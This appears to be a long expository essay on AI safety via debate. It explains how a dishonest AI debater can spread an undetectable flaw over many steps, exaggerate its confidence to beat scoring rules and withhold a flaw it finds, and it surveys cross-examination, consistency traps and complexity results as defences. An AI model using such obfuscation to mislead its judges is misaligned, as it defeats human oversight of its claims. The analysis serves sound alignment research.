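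On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) explains that the government has not said whether RSA is affected. If somebody factors RSA-2048, the example will still work with a larger number, unless the new method stays fast as numbers grow.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this argument to defeat a real debate, because the two sides' arguments look so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking its proof is much easier than factoring the number. If so, failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there is none, whereas failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. The judge could also learn to reject any argument that claims, one interval at a time, that there is no factor. One reader asked why the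 judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof, and for a standard primality test, a judge with some mathematical training probably could.

They thought practical cases would be harder to tell apart, and noted that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years. For example, Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

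A dishonest debater can use the same method whenever the honest debater can prove that something exists but can't produce an example. If there are 367 guests at a party, two of them must share a birthday, because there are only 366 possible dates. The dishonest debater goes through the calendar and claims, for each date, that at most one guest was born on it. At least one of these claims is false, but nobody can say which without knowing the guests' birthdays. Barnes and colleagues describe the general case, where the honest debater argues that some string of bits meets a condition and the dishonest debater denies it for each string separately. The judge could check the party claims by asking the guests, but there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 bits, so an honest debater who picks among them at random will almost certainly miss the false claim.

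### Spreading a wrong count

In the debate over how many primes lie below 100, the honest debater knew the true count in each half and could always challenge the wrong one. Barnes and colleagues considered debaters who can count exactly only in short ranges. For longer ranges, the debaters use estimates that are right on average, but whose errors tend to grow with the size of the range. Both debaters also know the exact total for one particular long range.

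Say this total is 50,000 and the dishonest debater claims 50,008. It has to divide the claimed total between two halves, which it estimates at 25,020 and 24,960. These add up to 49,980, which is 28 short of its claim, so it adds 14 to each and claims 25,034 and 24,974.

The honest debater has the same estimates, and each claim is exactly 14 above its estimate, so the debater has no reason to prefer one half to the other. The true counts might be 25,027 and 24,973, which would make the first claim 7 too high and the second 1 too high, but neither debater knows this.

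The honest debater picks a half at random, and the dishonest debater divides that half in the same way. On average, the excess falls from 8 to 4, then to 2, then to 1. Each piece contains a whole number of primes, so beyond this point most of the claims have to be exactly right. Ten splits give 1,024 possible pieces, and if the estimates are good, about 8 of them will have counts that are one too high. A random path then has a 1 in 128 chance of reaching a wrong count. When the pieces are short enough for the debaters to count exactly, the honest debater will probably be looking at a correct claim.

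An argument with *k* errors can survive if the debate has many more splits than log₂ *k*, since each random choice leaves out about half of the remaining errors. Poor estimates add errors, which makes it harder for the dishonest debater to hide. If the estimate for one half is 60 too high, the estimate for the other must be 52 too low to keep the total excess at 8, and the argument then contains far more than eight errors. So the dishonest debater needs estimates good enough to keep the errors few, but not so good that the honest debater can use them to find the errors.

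### Hidden flaws in school physics

Outside mathematics, the main evidence comes from the physics debates at OpenAI. In the debate about two pipes, the argument that Barnes could not fault while playing both sides was short:

1. If the height does not change and no energy is lost, the pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster.
2. The pressure is therefore higher in one pipe than in the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
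4. So water squirts farther from the pipe with the higher pressure.

Barnes believed each of these steps, even though the conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine if there were no friction. A valid argument for a difference would have needed friction or some other loss of energy, and this one had neither. Barnes therefore knew what the argument lacked, but not which step to challenge.

An expert in fluids would probably look first at step 3. In frictionless flow, the speed of a jet depends on the water's existing motion as well as its pressure, so the pipe with the lower pressure need not produce the weaker jet. If this is the mistake, a gap in one person's knowledge hid it, not the size of the argument. The case shows that someone can write an argument, know its conclusion is false and still be unable to say why, but it is weak evidence that a more knowledgeable debater would be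 stuck too.

The perpetual motion argument is simpler and more convincing, but Barnes and colleagues did not want the honest debater to have to rely on that to win. The judge would then have to compare the strength of two whole arguments instead of deciding one very small claim, and the team expected this to work badly on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

Barnes and Christiano later used the recipe to build argument trees for the iceberg problem and for problems about a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each entry in a tree is a question with an honest answer and a dishonest one. The dishonest answers to an entry's subquestions are supposed to imply the dishonest answer to the entry itself. In the first tree, for example, answering "yes" to the top two subquestions should imply that something speeds up.

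A tree contains a flaw if one of these implications fails or if a dishonest answer is clearly worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano found no easier way to locate the flaws than going through every entry. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake. As far as they could tell, such an argument was possible for every physics question they had studied.

One reader noticed that in the tree for the ball on a string, the honest debater's probabilities looked like those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and so doubted every part equally. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. The reply was that nobody had tested this systematically, and that people might not be naturally good at this strategy even if AI systems could use it. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether the flaws were difficult to find for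 anyone with that level of knowledge or only for the participants.

Barnes and Christiano also laid out honest arguments to see whether they looked different. Each tree had about 30 entries with less than half of it expanded. The debaters' answers at the leaves were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. Such small differences matter in a long argument. If a conclusion depends on 30 independent steps, each 96% likely to be true, it has only a 29% chance of being fully supported. At 99% per step, the chance is 74%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

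The honest debater's argument tree about the iceberg had more than 20 entries, and only one branch had reached a leaf. The debater would probably have lost at one entry, because the author had not thought carefully about which Wikipedia passages could support it. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including the slight buoyancy of air. An honest argument can therefore contain weak steps too, which makes a hidden flaw in a dishonest argument harder to recognise.

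The judge also could not identify dishonest arguments by asking whether they match how the debater reached its belief, because an honest debater may have used an intuition or shortcut that it has to replace with a long explanation for the judge.

### Spread flaws and planted flaws

In all these constructions, the debater spreads its uncertainty over many steps and doesn't know which one contains the flaw. A debater can also plant a flaw and remember where it is, as Ruth did with her invented receipt. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who wrote laws for the state legislature. Moses knew exactly which phrases in the laws gave him enormous power, but they were hard for the legislators to notice, and those who voted for the laws didn't realise how much power they were giving him.

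The same difference exists in software. A programmer who hides a back door in a large program knows which lines open it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe code that fails in a way neither debater can readily identify, so even a willing author could not point to the faulty line.

To spread a flaw across an argument, rather than plant it in a step it knows is false, a dishonest debater must choose subclaims whose truth it cannot work out. If it could easily settle a subclaim, an honest debater with the same abilities could settle it too and would know where to attack. To obfuscate well, the dishonest debater must therefore judge accurately which subclaims it cannot settle.

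One reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that the chance of error has to be spread over many leaves, which is easy when the subclaims are about possible factors of a number but may often be hard in other subjects. The reply distinguished factoring from tasks such as finding the best option of some kind, where a debater usually finds better answers the longer it works. In those tasks, giving the honest debater more computation may be enough to expose a poor answer. Factoring allows almost no partial progress, since a debater that rules out a trillion possible factors of RSA-2048 is essentially no closer to finding one.

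The text of an argument may not reveal whether its author knows where the flaw is. A debater could multiply two primes it chose and then deny, interval by interval, that the product has any factors. Another debater could make the same kind of list for RSA-2048, whose factors it doesn't know. The two lists would look alike, but only the first debater could point to the false denials if asked.

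## Why questions do not find a flaw the debater cannot locate

Suppose the dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below its square root. It divides the range into 1,024 intervals and claims that each contains no such factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and the debater chooses the intervals so that, as far as either debater can tell, the smaller factor is equally likely to be in any of them. The operator saves a copy of the dishonest debater at this point, and the honest debater may ask the copy as many questions as it likes. A judge might reject this argument just because factoring is so hard, but its steps are precise enough to show what each kind of question achieves.

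### Five questions for the copy

The honest debater might begin by asking what a claim means, such as whether interval 412 includes its endpoints or whether "factor" includes the number 1. Every copy gives the same reply, because the debater had a definite meaning in mind and gains nothing by changing it. In the iceberg debate, a question like this defeated the dishonest debater because each reading of "the iceberg" led to a mistake that the honest debater could identify. In this debate, the honest debater ends up with 1,024 precise statements about numbers and no reason to attack one rather than another.

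The honest debater could then ask whether the dishonest debater stands by every claim. The copies say yes to all 1,024, and no two of their answers conflict. As far as either debater knows, any 1,023 of the claims could all be true, because the factor could be in the remaining interval. The full set conflicts only with the result of the primality test, and the dishonest debater says the proof that the test works must contain a mistake.

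Asking which claim is weakest doesn't help either. The debater chose the intervals so that every claim would be equally strong, and a truthful copy would say so. If each copy named an interval at random, ten copies would probably name ten different ones, and the honest debater could show the judge that they disagree. The dishonest debater avoids this by having a fixed reply.

A question about confidence comes closer to exposing a lie. Each claim has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true, or about 99.9%. If the copies gave that figure, the honest debater could point out that a conclusion resting on 1,024 independent steps has only a 37% chance of being fully supported. So the copies need to say something like 99.9999%, which raises the figure for the whole argument to 99.9%. They can all give this answer, which exaggerates each step's probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

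Barnes and Christiano changed the scoring to discourage such exaggeration. If a claim is 98% likely to be true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, it will look better than an honest debater 98% of the time, so a rule that counts only wins would reward it. They used a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater its best average score when it states its real probability. With a logarithmic rule, the honest debater's average advantage in this example is about 0.086 points. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 99.9999%, the advantage falls to about 0.006 points and comes entirely from the one debate in 1,024 that reaches the false claim, because the dishonest debater scores slightly better in all the others. Someone must also find out whether the final claim is true, which nobody can do for an interval of this size.

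The dishonest debater has the most to hide when the honest debater asks how it came to make the argument. The true answer is that it knew the number had factors and split its denial into claims about smaller ranges so that nobody could tell which claim was false. But it can anticipate the question, so its copies can all give the same false answer, perhaps that it divided the range because nobody could search all of it at once.

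The judge cannot solve this problem by trusting only arguments that match how the debater reached its belief, because honest debaters often fail that test too. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident in far more claims than they could support to that level, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could check.

Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to claim that the rule did well on each half of the training data, then split each half again when challenged. The model no longer has a record of how the rule did on particular examples, so this is not how it came to rely on the rule. If one of the claims were wrong, the model could not identify which one.

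### Answers the honest debater could have written itself

If the two debaters are copies of one model and share what they know, the honest debater could have predicted all of these answers. They give it no new information about where the flaw is. Let *L* be the number of the interval that contains the factor, *K* everything that the debaters know or can work out, and *a* an answer from a copy. By Bayes' rule,

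P(*L* = *i* | *a*, *K*) = P(*L* = *i* | *K*) × P(*a* | *L* = *i*, *K*) / P(*a* | *K*).

A copy that doesn't know where the factor is can base its answer only on *K* and perhaps on chance. It is just as likely to answer *a* if the factor is in interval 3 as if it is in interval 900. So P(*a* | *L* = *i*, *K*) equals P(*a* | *K*), and the two cancel in Bayes' rule. The probability that the factor is in any given interval therefore stays at 1 in 1,024 after the question.

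The only thing the copies could add is computing time. A hundred copies working at the same time can do a hundred times as much calculation as one, and might discover a fact that the honest debater had no time to work out. But the operator could give that computing time directly to the honest debater, who would then not have to rely on a dishonest copy to report its findings.

An honest debater with the same knowledge could also have predicted the answers about the iceberg, but it still needed the copies to give them because the judge could not otherwise know what the dishonest debater had meant. Once cross-examination put that meaning on record, the honest debater knew how to attack it. It does not know how to attack the argument about the list of intervals, even when cross-examination has made that argument clear. As Shah and colleagues put it, the opponent can then do no better than guess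 at random.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that covers every possible question, including those nobody has thought of yet. The proof treats the honest debater and the judge as a single checker, which sees the whole argument tree, may exchange any messages with the dishonest debater, and may check up to *m* leaves. Each claim splits into *q* subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold, and the tree has *d* levels of splits, so it has *q*ᵈ leaves.

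1. Start with a tree in which every leaf is true, and let the debater answer questions in some fixed way. The checker looks at no more than *m* of the *q*ᵈ leaves, so there must be at least one leaf that it has at most an *m*/*q*ᵈ chance of looking at.
2. Make that leaf false and change nothing else, including the way the debater answers. The conclusion is now false.
3. Unless the checker happens to look at that leaf, it sees the same tree, hears the same answers and gets the same results as before. It therefore gives the same verdict.

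With 1,024 leaves and ten checks, the checker's chance of accepting the conclusion differs by at most one percentage point between the true case and the false one, no matter how many questions it asks. To be right at least 90% of the time in both cases, it would still have to check at least 820 leaves.

The argument depends on the debater answering in the same way after the leaf becomes false. A debater that does not know which leaf is false does this automatically. The proof also assumes that human judgement is a black box that gives one verdict at a time, so checking a leaf is the only way to learn whether it is true. An honest debater might do better if it could work out some leaves by other means or see a pattern in them. Li and colleagues conclude that a more powerful form of debate will have to relax this assumption.

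### Searching for a step that must be wrong

Once the copies have fixed the argument, the honest debater faces a search problem. It knows a flaw exists, because a false conclusion cannot follow from true leaves by valid inferences. Often it could recognise the bad step if someone pointed to it. For example, if it were given a factor of RSA-2048, it could confirm the factor with a single division and see which interval contains it. In complexity theory, TFNP is the class of search problems in which a solution always exists and is easy to check. Some of these problems appear to be very hard to solve.

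*Towards a unified complexity theory of total functions* (Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2018) defines a problem of this kind called Wrong Proof. The input is a small program that takes a line number and prints that line of a formal proof. The proof has 2 to the power *n* lines, far too many to read, and two of them contradict each other. Since the rules of the proof system never lead from true statements to a false one, at least one line must break the rules. The task is to find such a line, and a computer can quickly check any one line against the earlier lines it cites.

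This program behaves like an ideal set of frozen copies. It answers every question directly, gives the same answer each time, and has no information about why the question was asked. The searcher can even read its code. No form of cross-examination could commit a debater more firmly to its answers, but the searcher still has to find the bad line.

To show how hard this can be, Goldberg and Papadimitriou begin with a function that has 2ⁿ possible inputs and at most 2ⁿ − 1 possible outputs. Two inputs must have the same output, just as two of 367 guests must share a birthday. Such a pair is a collision. They then construct a long proof in two parts:

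- One part correctly proves that a collision exists. It reduces the problem by one input and one output at a time, until there are two inputs left and only one output.
- The other part claims to prove that no collision exists. It goes through every pair of inputs and asserts that the two outputs differ.

The two parts contradict each other, and the mistake must be in the part meant to rule out the collision. Anyone who finds the bad line can read off the colliding pair from it. With *n* = 100, that part must cover about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ pairs. But someone can write the program that prints the proof without knowing any collision, so they may not know which line is wrong.

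Finding the bad line is therefore at least as hard as finding a collision. Factoring can be turned into a collision problem using random choices, so a fast method for Wrong Proof would also give a fast method for factoring large numbers. Much like the list of intervals, the false part of the proof is a claim that something doesn't exist, split into a denial of each possible case.

The search is hard only because the proof is too long to write out. *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (2026) points out that a computer can quickly find the error in a fully written proof by checking each step in turn. Someone who went through all 400 entries would find Owen's false receipt within an afternoon. Similarly, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says that expanding an entire debate would expose an obfuscated argument as false, but the debaters don't have enough computation to do this.

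A reader can also be certain that a proof is wrong without having seen a bad step. In 1985, Haken showed that in a simple proof system called resolution, every proof of the pigeonhole principle (the rule behind the shared birthdays) has to be exponentially long. If somebody presents a much shorter one, its length alone shows that it contains an invalid step. *Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (Li, Li and Ren, 2024) studies how hard it is to find that step when the proof is still too long to read in full. It shows that the task is as hard as every problem in a class built on local search, in which one keeps moving to a better neighbouring option until there is none. Such a search always ends, but it may take exponentially many steps.

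In Haken's case the conclusion is true, so an opponent would be right to object to the short proof but wrong to deny the conclusion. An honest debater may have excellent grounds for saying "there is an error somewhere", as Barnes did in the debate about the two pipes. But these grounds concern the argument as a whole and don't show which step is wrong.

These theorems show that an opponent who knows exactly what an argument says, and knows that it is wrong, cannot always find the mistake. They concern proofs constructed to be difficult, so they don't establish how often an argument about medicine or law would be as hard to search. Li, Xun and colleagues note that identifying a false subclaim may take much more computation than producing the subclaims did. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the same imbalance as a strategy, in which a dishonest debater divides an easy question into hard ones.

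### What the judge hears from each side

Even with frozen copies to question, a judge hears the same things about a sound argument of 1,024 steps as about an obfuscated one with a single false step. In both cases, the author's copies explain their terms, stand by every step and say they are almost certain, while the opponent says there is an error somewhere but it would take too long to find. In the interview with Filan, Barnes compared this to listening to two physicists discuss a problem you don't understand, each saying there is a flaw in the other's argument.

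The debater who made the argument can also cross-examine copies of its opponent. If it asks which step is false, the copies say they don't know. If it asks which half of the argument contains the error, they say either half is equally likely. If it asks why they believe there is an error, they say they have a good argument for the opposite answer. A dishonest opponent could give the same answers that an honest one would give sincerely.

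Under the 2020 rules, a questioner can show the judge that a debater is avoiding a question. If the honest debater is asked where an obfuscated argument fails and replies "I don't know which step", it may seem to be avoiding the question, especially to a judge who expects a critic to be specific. Cross-examination could therefore make the honest debater look worse than if it had not been questioned.

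Checking one step hardly helps. If a judge is undecided between the two cases and finds that a randomly chosen step is true, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.02%. A simple rule about the burden of proof doesn't work either, because a judge who accepts every argument until somebody points to a false step will accept the obfuscated ones. If the judge instead rejects an argument whenever the opponent alleges an error, every long argument will fail, however sound, since the opponent can always allege one.

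One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater should start a separate debate about whether its opponent's argument is obfuscated. According to the reply, this was the obvious next step, but the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may just feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, using forces might seem fishy where an argument about energy is usually simpler. But in quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and a judge is in the same position on most questions where debate would be useful.

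Barnes and Christiano distinguish two reasons why the honest debater may be unable to convince the judge. The first is that every argument the judge could follow is so long and awkward that the debater would not notice an error in it. The debater then has no ability to find errors that it could demonstrate, and its confidence in its argument has to come from somewhere else. The second is that the debater would notice an error but cannot prove this to the judge. Testing whether the debater can find errors could help in the second case, but in the first it would only confirm that the debater can't.

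### When the debater could know more

A debater that cannot find the flaw in its argument might find it with more time. This is a good reply when the question asks for the best option of some kind, where longer work usually produces better answers. The discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests giving first one debater and then the other more computation, to see whether the winner changes.

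But a dishonest debater can make the search much longer by adding relatively few claims. Each extra level of the logic tree adds two claims to the path that the judge sees and doubles the number of leaves. Going from ten levels to thirty means stating 60 claims instead of 20, while the leaves increase from 1,024 to more than a billion. If the frozen copy does find the flaw after thinking for longer, it also has a strong incentive not to reveal it. An honest debater with the same ability and extra time would find the flaw too. More thinking can therefore defeat some obfuscated arguments, but only by making the search easier, and it works just as well without any questions.

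The debater may have deliberately avoided finding out where the flaw is. Owen might have an unopened envelope of delivery notes in his desk that would show which receipt is false. If the auditor asks his copies whether he compared the receipts with the delivery notes, she may learn that the notes exist and ask to see them. The question helps her because she and Owen know different things. If she were a copy of Owen, she would already know about the envelope and could open it herself. Ignorance protects a dishonest AI debater only when finding the flaw would take more work than the honest debater can do, and then it doesn't matter whether the dishonest debater chose not to look.

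The judge might still learn something by asking "did you check this?". *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models a debater's abilities as a source that answers any question with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". For every interval in the list, this source would answer "I don't know", but the dishonest debater writes "no factor here". The debater therefore misrepresents what it knows 1,024 times, although only one of its claims about the number is false.

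These misstatements occur throughout the argument, so a judge who could recognise them would not need to find the false step. Asking the copies directly is not enough, because they can all say that they checked. The judge also cannot reject every claim that a debater has not fully checked, because an honest debater that relies on a well-tested rule of thumb would lose too. But a question that only a debater with the relevant knowledge could answer would give the judge evidence that the other questions don't.

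The argument from shared knowledge fails if the dishonest debater planted the flaw and the honest debater has no access to what it knows. If the dishonest debater made the number by multiplying two primes, it knows which interval contains the factor, so its answers may depend on where the factor is, and the two terms in Bayes' rule need not cancel. Even so, asking it about each interval may reveal nothing, because it can say "no factor here" in exactly the same way all 1,024 times.

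A dishonest debater is in more trouble if a question forces it to invent something. Each copy asked where the number came from has to make up an answer without knowing what the others have said, as Ruth's copies had to with the folding chairs.

If the debaters share their internal activations, as the 2018 proposal suggested, the honest debater can see the two primes and knows which claim to attack. Cross-examination then works as Barnes and colleagues intended, by preventing the dishonest debater from changing that claim. Questioning is therefore useful against a planted flaw whether or not the honest debater can see it, so a dishonest debater has a reason not to plant one. Training with cross-examination might push dishonest debaters towards flaws that they cannot locate themselves. This prediction is based on the incentives, and it depends on whether a model can learn to build such arguments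 reliably.

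## Contradictions that questioning can still expose

The honest debater may win without finding the flaw by showing that its opponent's answers contradict each other. Under the 2020 rules, a clear contradiction decides the debate even if nobody learns which step was false. The honest debater can look for a contradiction with a consistency trap, which is a set of questions whose answers must agree if the opponent has one fixed position.

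One reader of the write-up by Barnes and colleagues compared a debater without a fixed position to someone who cheats in a word-guessing game. The cheat never settles on a word and, whenever a guess comes close, switches to another that fits all the answers so far. Listeners will hear no contradiction, but two copies of the cheat in separate rooms would probably name different words. Asking several copies the same question is enough to catch this. An obfuscating debater has usually settled on its answers, so the honest debater needs to ask different questions whose answers must be consistent with each other.

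### One subclaim in two branches

Suppose a debater argues that a new engine is both powerful and durable. The branch of the argument about power depends on the engine running above 900 degrees, and the branch about durability depends on it staying below 800. The judge sees only one branch, so they would never notice the conflict.

The honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate how hot the engine runs. Any answer leaves at least one branch without support, and the honest debater can attack that branch without knowing the engine's real temperature. If copies give different temperatures in different branches, the honest debater shows the judge both answers. In this case, the contradiction also shows where the argument fails.

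A careful obfuscating debater never creates such a conflict. In the formal logic example from Barnes and Christiano, the debater argues for a false claim F using A, A ⇒ F, and further claims such as B ⇒ A. If A and F were both true, every claim in the tree would be true, whether or not B and C were. The debater can answer as if A and F were true and never contradict itself, no matter how many branches mention A. Owen also avoids contradiction, because he reads every amount from the same list. If the auditor asks about the March entries and later about the equipment entries, he gives the same amount each time for any receipt that belongs to both.

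Another reader of the 2020 write-up noticed that copies can also agree without having a position if they answer "yes" to every question. The reader suggested randomly negating the question, so one copy might hear "is the animal a dog?" and another "is the animal not a dog?". This catches a debater that always says "yes", but not one that answers from a fixed false position.

Questioning that looks for contradictions can also catch an honest debater that uses one term for two things. In one reader's example, *x* means 2 in one place and 4 in another because the debater squared it in between. A judge who compared answers word for word might even treat "dog" and "canine" as a contradiction. The judge would resolve most of these cases by reading more of the context, but that takes time.

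Guan and colleagues use consistency in a much stronger test, which can expose a false result without anyone finding the mistake. The system under examination carries out a whole computation, records the value at every stage, and encodes the record with an error-correcting code. In a simple code, the numbers 3 and 5 start a straight line that continues 7, 9, 11. If someone changes the 5 to a 6, the line continues 9, 12, 15. Changing one value therefore affects almost the whole encoded record, and a checker who reads a few places at random will probably notice if the record is inconsistent. The checker rewinds the system before each question, so no answer can depend on the others.

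Questioning can catch even a single false step in the calculation, but not a false fact that came from outside it, such as a wrong human judgement. The checker therefore tests a random sample of the outside facts directly. The sample is enough only if the computation is robust, meaning that a small share of wrong facts could not change the result.

In an experiment by Guan and colleagues, the computation queried an image classifier on as many as 67 million random six-pixel views of a handwritten digit and reported whether most of them looked like a particular digit. The checker needed a median of about 76 queries to the classifier. A few wrong answers would not overturn a clear majority, but a single false receipt makes Owen's total wrong. His addition is correct, so the code would find no error, and a sample of the receipts would probably miss the false one.

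The system must also be able to carry out and record the whole computation. At the largest sizes, this took about 60 times as long as just running it. A debater cannot do this for an argument with 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

### Conditional questions

Suppose an argument depends on two claims, A and B, and the honest debater knows that exactly one of them is false but not which. If it gives each claim a 50% chance of being true, a judge who multiplies the figures will get a 25% chance that both are true, even though the honest debater is certain that they aren't both true. But under the rules, debaters assess each claim as if the earlier ones were true, so the honest debater can instead give A 50% and B 0%. The product is then 0.5 × 0 = 0, which matches what the honest debater believes.

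The honest debater can also ask its opponent's copies conditional questions. In the debate about RSA-2048, the dishonest debater needs to exaggerate only slightly its confidence that each interval contains no factor. But suppose the honest debater asks, "If the first 1,023 intervals contain no factor, how likely is it that the last one contains none?" The truthful answer is 0%, because the factor must be in one of the intervals, but the dishonest debater has to answer close to 100%.

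More generally, if the factor isn't in any interval before number *k*, the probability that it isn't in interval *k* either is (1,024 − *k*)/(1,025 − *k*).

| Interval | Honest debater's probability that it contains no factor, if no earlier interval does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 512 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 1,020 | 80% |
| 1,023 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 0% |

These figures express the honest debater's doubt exactly, but they don't show where the factor is, because the doubt always accumulates at the end of the list. If the debaters went through the list backwards, the 0% would belong to interval 1.

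If the debate moves to interval 1,024, the claim there is almost certainly true. The honest debater was still right to say 0%, because that figure applied only if all the earlier claims were true, and one of them was false. But the honest debater cannot prove this without finding the false claim. A judge who forgot the condition would see the honest debater give 0% to a true claim, and under a logarithmic scoring rule the debater would lose an unlimited number of points.

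Assuming that the first 1,023 intervals contain no factor doesn't settle the matter either. Under that assumption, the last interval contains a factor only if the number is composite, and whether it is composite was the debaters' original question.

To catch a contradiction, the honest debater can ask different copies for probabilities that have to fit together. For any two claims,

P(A) × P(B if A) = P(B) × P(A if B).

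If a debater's answers break this rule, its figures don't come from a single set of beliefs. The dishonest debater can avoid breaking it by answering as if it believed that RSA-2048 was prime. It would then say that every interval was empty, whatever the question asked it to assume about the others, and all its answers would be consistent.

An honest debater can break the rule by confusing the probability of a claim on its own with its probability given other claims. Specialists make this mistake too. An early version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues had an error in its main theorem because a definition used conditional probabilities where it needed unconditional ones.

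### Confidence that does not add up

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be true, and the copies give each step a 99.9% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. The honest debater can ask some copies about individual steps and another copy about the whole argument. Answers of 99.9% for each step and 99% for the whole argument would contradict each other.

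The last question has to be whether all the steps are correct, not whether the conclusion is true. A conclusion can be true even when an argument for it fails, so a debater could assign the conclusion a 99% probability without contradicting itself.

The figure of 37% also depends on the steps being independent. The same 99.9% for each step allows very different figures for the whole argument, depending on how the possible errors are related:

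- If a single cause would make every step false at once, the chance that they are all true is 99.9%. This could happen if every step relied on readings from the same thermometer.
- If the errors are independent, the chance is about 37%.
- If exactly one step must be false, but nobody knows which, the chance is 0%.

An obfuscated argument with one false step belongs to the last case. The honest debater would therefore assign a probability of 99.9% to each step and 0% to the whole argument. A judge who assumed the steps were independent would expect 37% for the whole argument and might accuse the honest debater of contradicting itself.

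The dishonest debater can defend its 99% confidence in the whole argument by saying that its steps are correlated and tend to be true or false together. But if each of the 1,000 steps is 99.9% likely to be true, the average number of false steps is one. With only a 1% chance that any step is false, the debater must then accept that an argument containing an error has about 100 false steps on average. If 100 steps are false, checking ten at random would find at least one of them about 65% of the time.

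The honest debater could ask the judge to make this check, but doing so would probably backfire. The argument contains only one false step, so the ten checks have a 99% chance of finding no error, and the judge would take that result as support for the dishonest debater. The dishonest debater could also avoid the question of correlation by raising its figure for each step to 99.9999%, as in the debate about RSA-2048.

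A sound argument can also seem contradictory under this questioning. An expert who relies on experience may be surer of the whole argument than the figures for its separate steps justify, and the judge then has to decide whether to believe that experience explains the difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think judges should distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise subclaims, and accept that this will rule out some correct arguments.

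### A principle that rules out the conclusion

Suppose an inventor shows a manager a box and claims that it produces electricity forever. An engineer knows that this is impossible but can't find the trick, and the manager has never heard of the conservation of energy. The inventor plugs something in, and it works. When the engineer objects that nothing can produce energy endlessly, the inventor points to the sun, which has been shining for as long as anyone can tell.

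If the inventor and the engineer were AI debaters, the engineer could question a copy of the inventor whose memory the operator had cleared. The copy wouldn't know about the argument over the box, so if asked whether a machine can produce energy without limit, it would say no. The engineer could then show the manager this answer.

The manager has learned that the debater accepts a general principle when it has no reason to deny it, and that its claim about the box conflicts with this principle. The manager can see this without understanding the physics, as long as the two statements plainly conflict, but still doesn't know what is wrong with the box.

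This trap works only if the copy doesn't know which side it is on. Under the 2020 rules, the copy would know it was defending the box, so it could deny the principle or add an exception. The later proposal from Google DeepMind suits the trap better because it lets a debater erase its opponent's memory of the debate.

The trap could also work in the debate about RSA-2048. The dishonest debater says the proof behind the primality test must contain a mistake. A copy of that debater that has never heard of the debate would probably say the test is reliable. The honest debater could then show the judge, without knowing where the factor is, that its opponent's only reply to the test conflicts with what the opponent's own copies say.

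Both debaters are copies of the same model, so the engineer's copies would give the same answer as the inventor's. That doesn't hurt the engineer, who has been giving that answer all along. A stronger objection is that if the manager can trust a copy with no memory of the debate, the manager could just ask it about the box and skip the debate. But the manager, as judge, doesn't have to know in advance which answers to trust. If debaters lose points for contradictions, answering honestly everywhere avoids that penalty, so training should favour it.

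The dishonest debater can try to escape by accepting the principle and denying that it applies. It might say that the box draws energy from an unidentified source. In Barnes's debate about the two pipes, it could agree that perpetual motion is impossible but deny that a difference between the jets would allow it. The honest debater would then have to show how someone could build a perpetual motion machine using that difference. This argument could be long too, but the honest debater would at least be defending steps it understood instead of searching for a mistake in its opponent's.

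The dishonest debater could also reject the principle everywhere. One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post argued that wrong beliefs come in sets, in which each belief explains away the contradictions caused by another. A model could learn an entire false physics of this kind and answer every question consistently. But it would then have trouble in debates where it had to defend a correct answer that depended on real physics.

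Questions about general principles can also make an honest debater look inconsistent, because people often state these principles too simply. "Energy can be neither created nor destroyed" is true only if mass counts as a form of energy. A copy of the debater might agree with the simple version when asked about it in isolation, while the debater might have to qualify it in a debate about nuclear reactors. The opponent could then present the qualification as a contradiction.

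The judge now has to decide whether to believe the debater, rather than whether one small step is true. Recursion was meant to spare the judge this kind of general assessment. A reader of the 2020 write-up predicted that a debater caught in a contradiction would argue that the point was irrelevant, so the judge would have to decide how much it mattered. If several subclaims depended on the same inconsistent answer, the judge would also have to decide whether to count that as one contradiction or several.

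The same reader saw a possible advantage for training. If both debaters lie and a debate ends as soon as one is caught, the one that lies more often will usually be caught first. Training would then reward a debater for becoming somewhat less dishonest. Barnes and colleagues had feared that their rules would not reward this. But the reader noted that the advantage depends on how strictly judges punish false statements about irrelevant points.

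### Small biases over many rounds

A debater can also mislead a judge with reports that are all close to the truth. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, but the debater chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but also picks up the idea about maintenance, which nobody has examined.

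In the mathematical version, a debater reports in each round the probability that the next bit of a computation will be 1. The cross-examiner estimates the same probability by running that step many times, and challenges the report if it differs from the estimate by at least 1/(2*d*). The number *d* is at least 150, and is larger for computations whose results are more sensitive to small errors. With *d* = 150, the threshold is a third of a percentage point.

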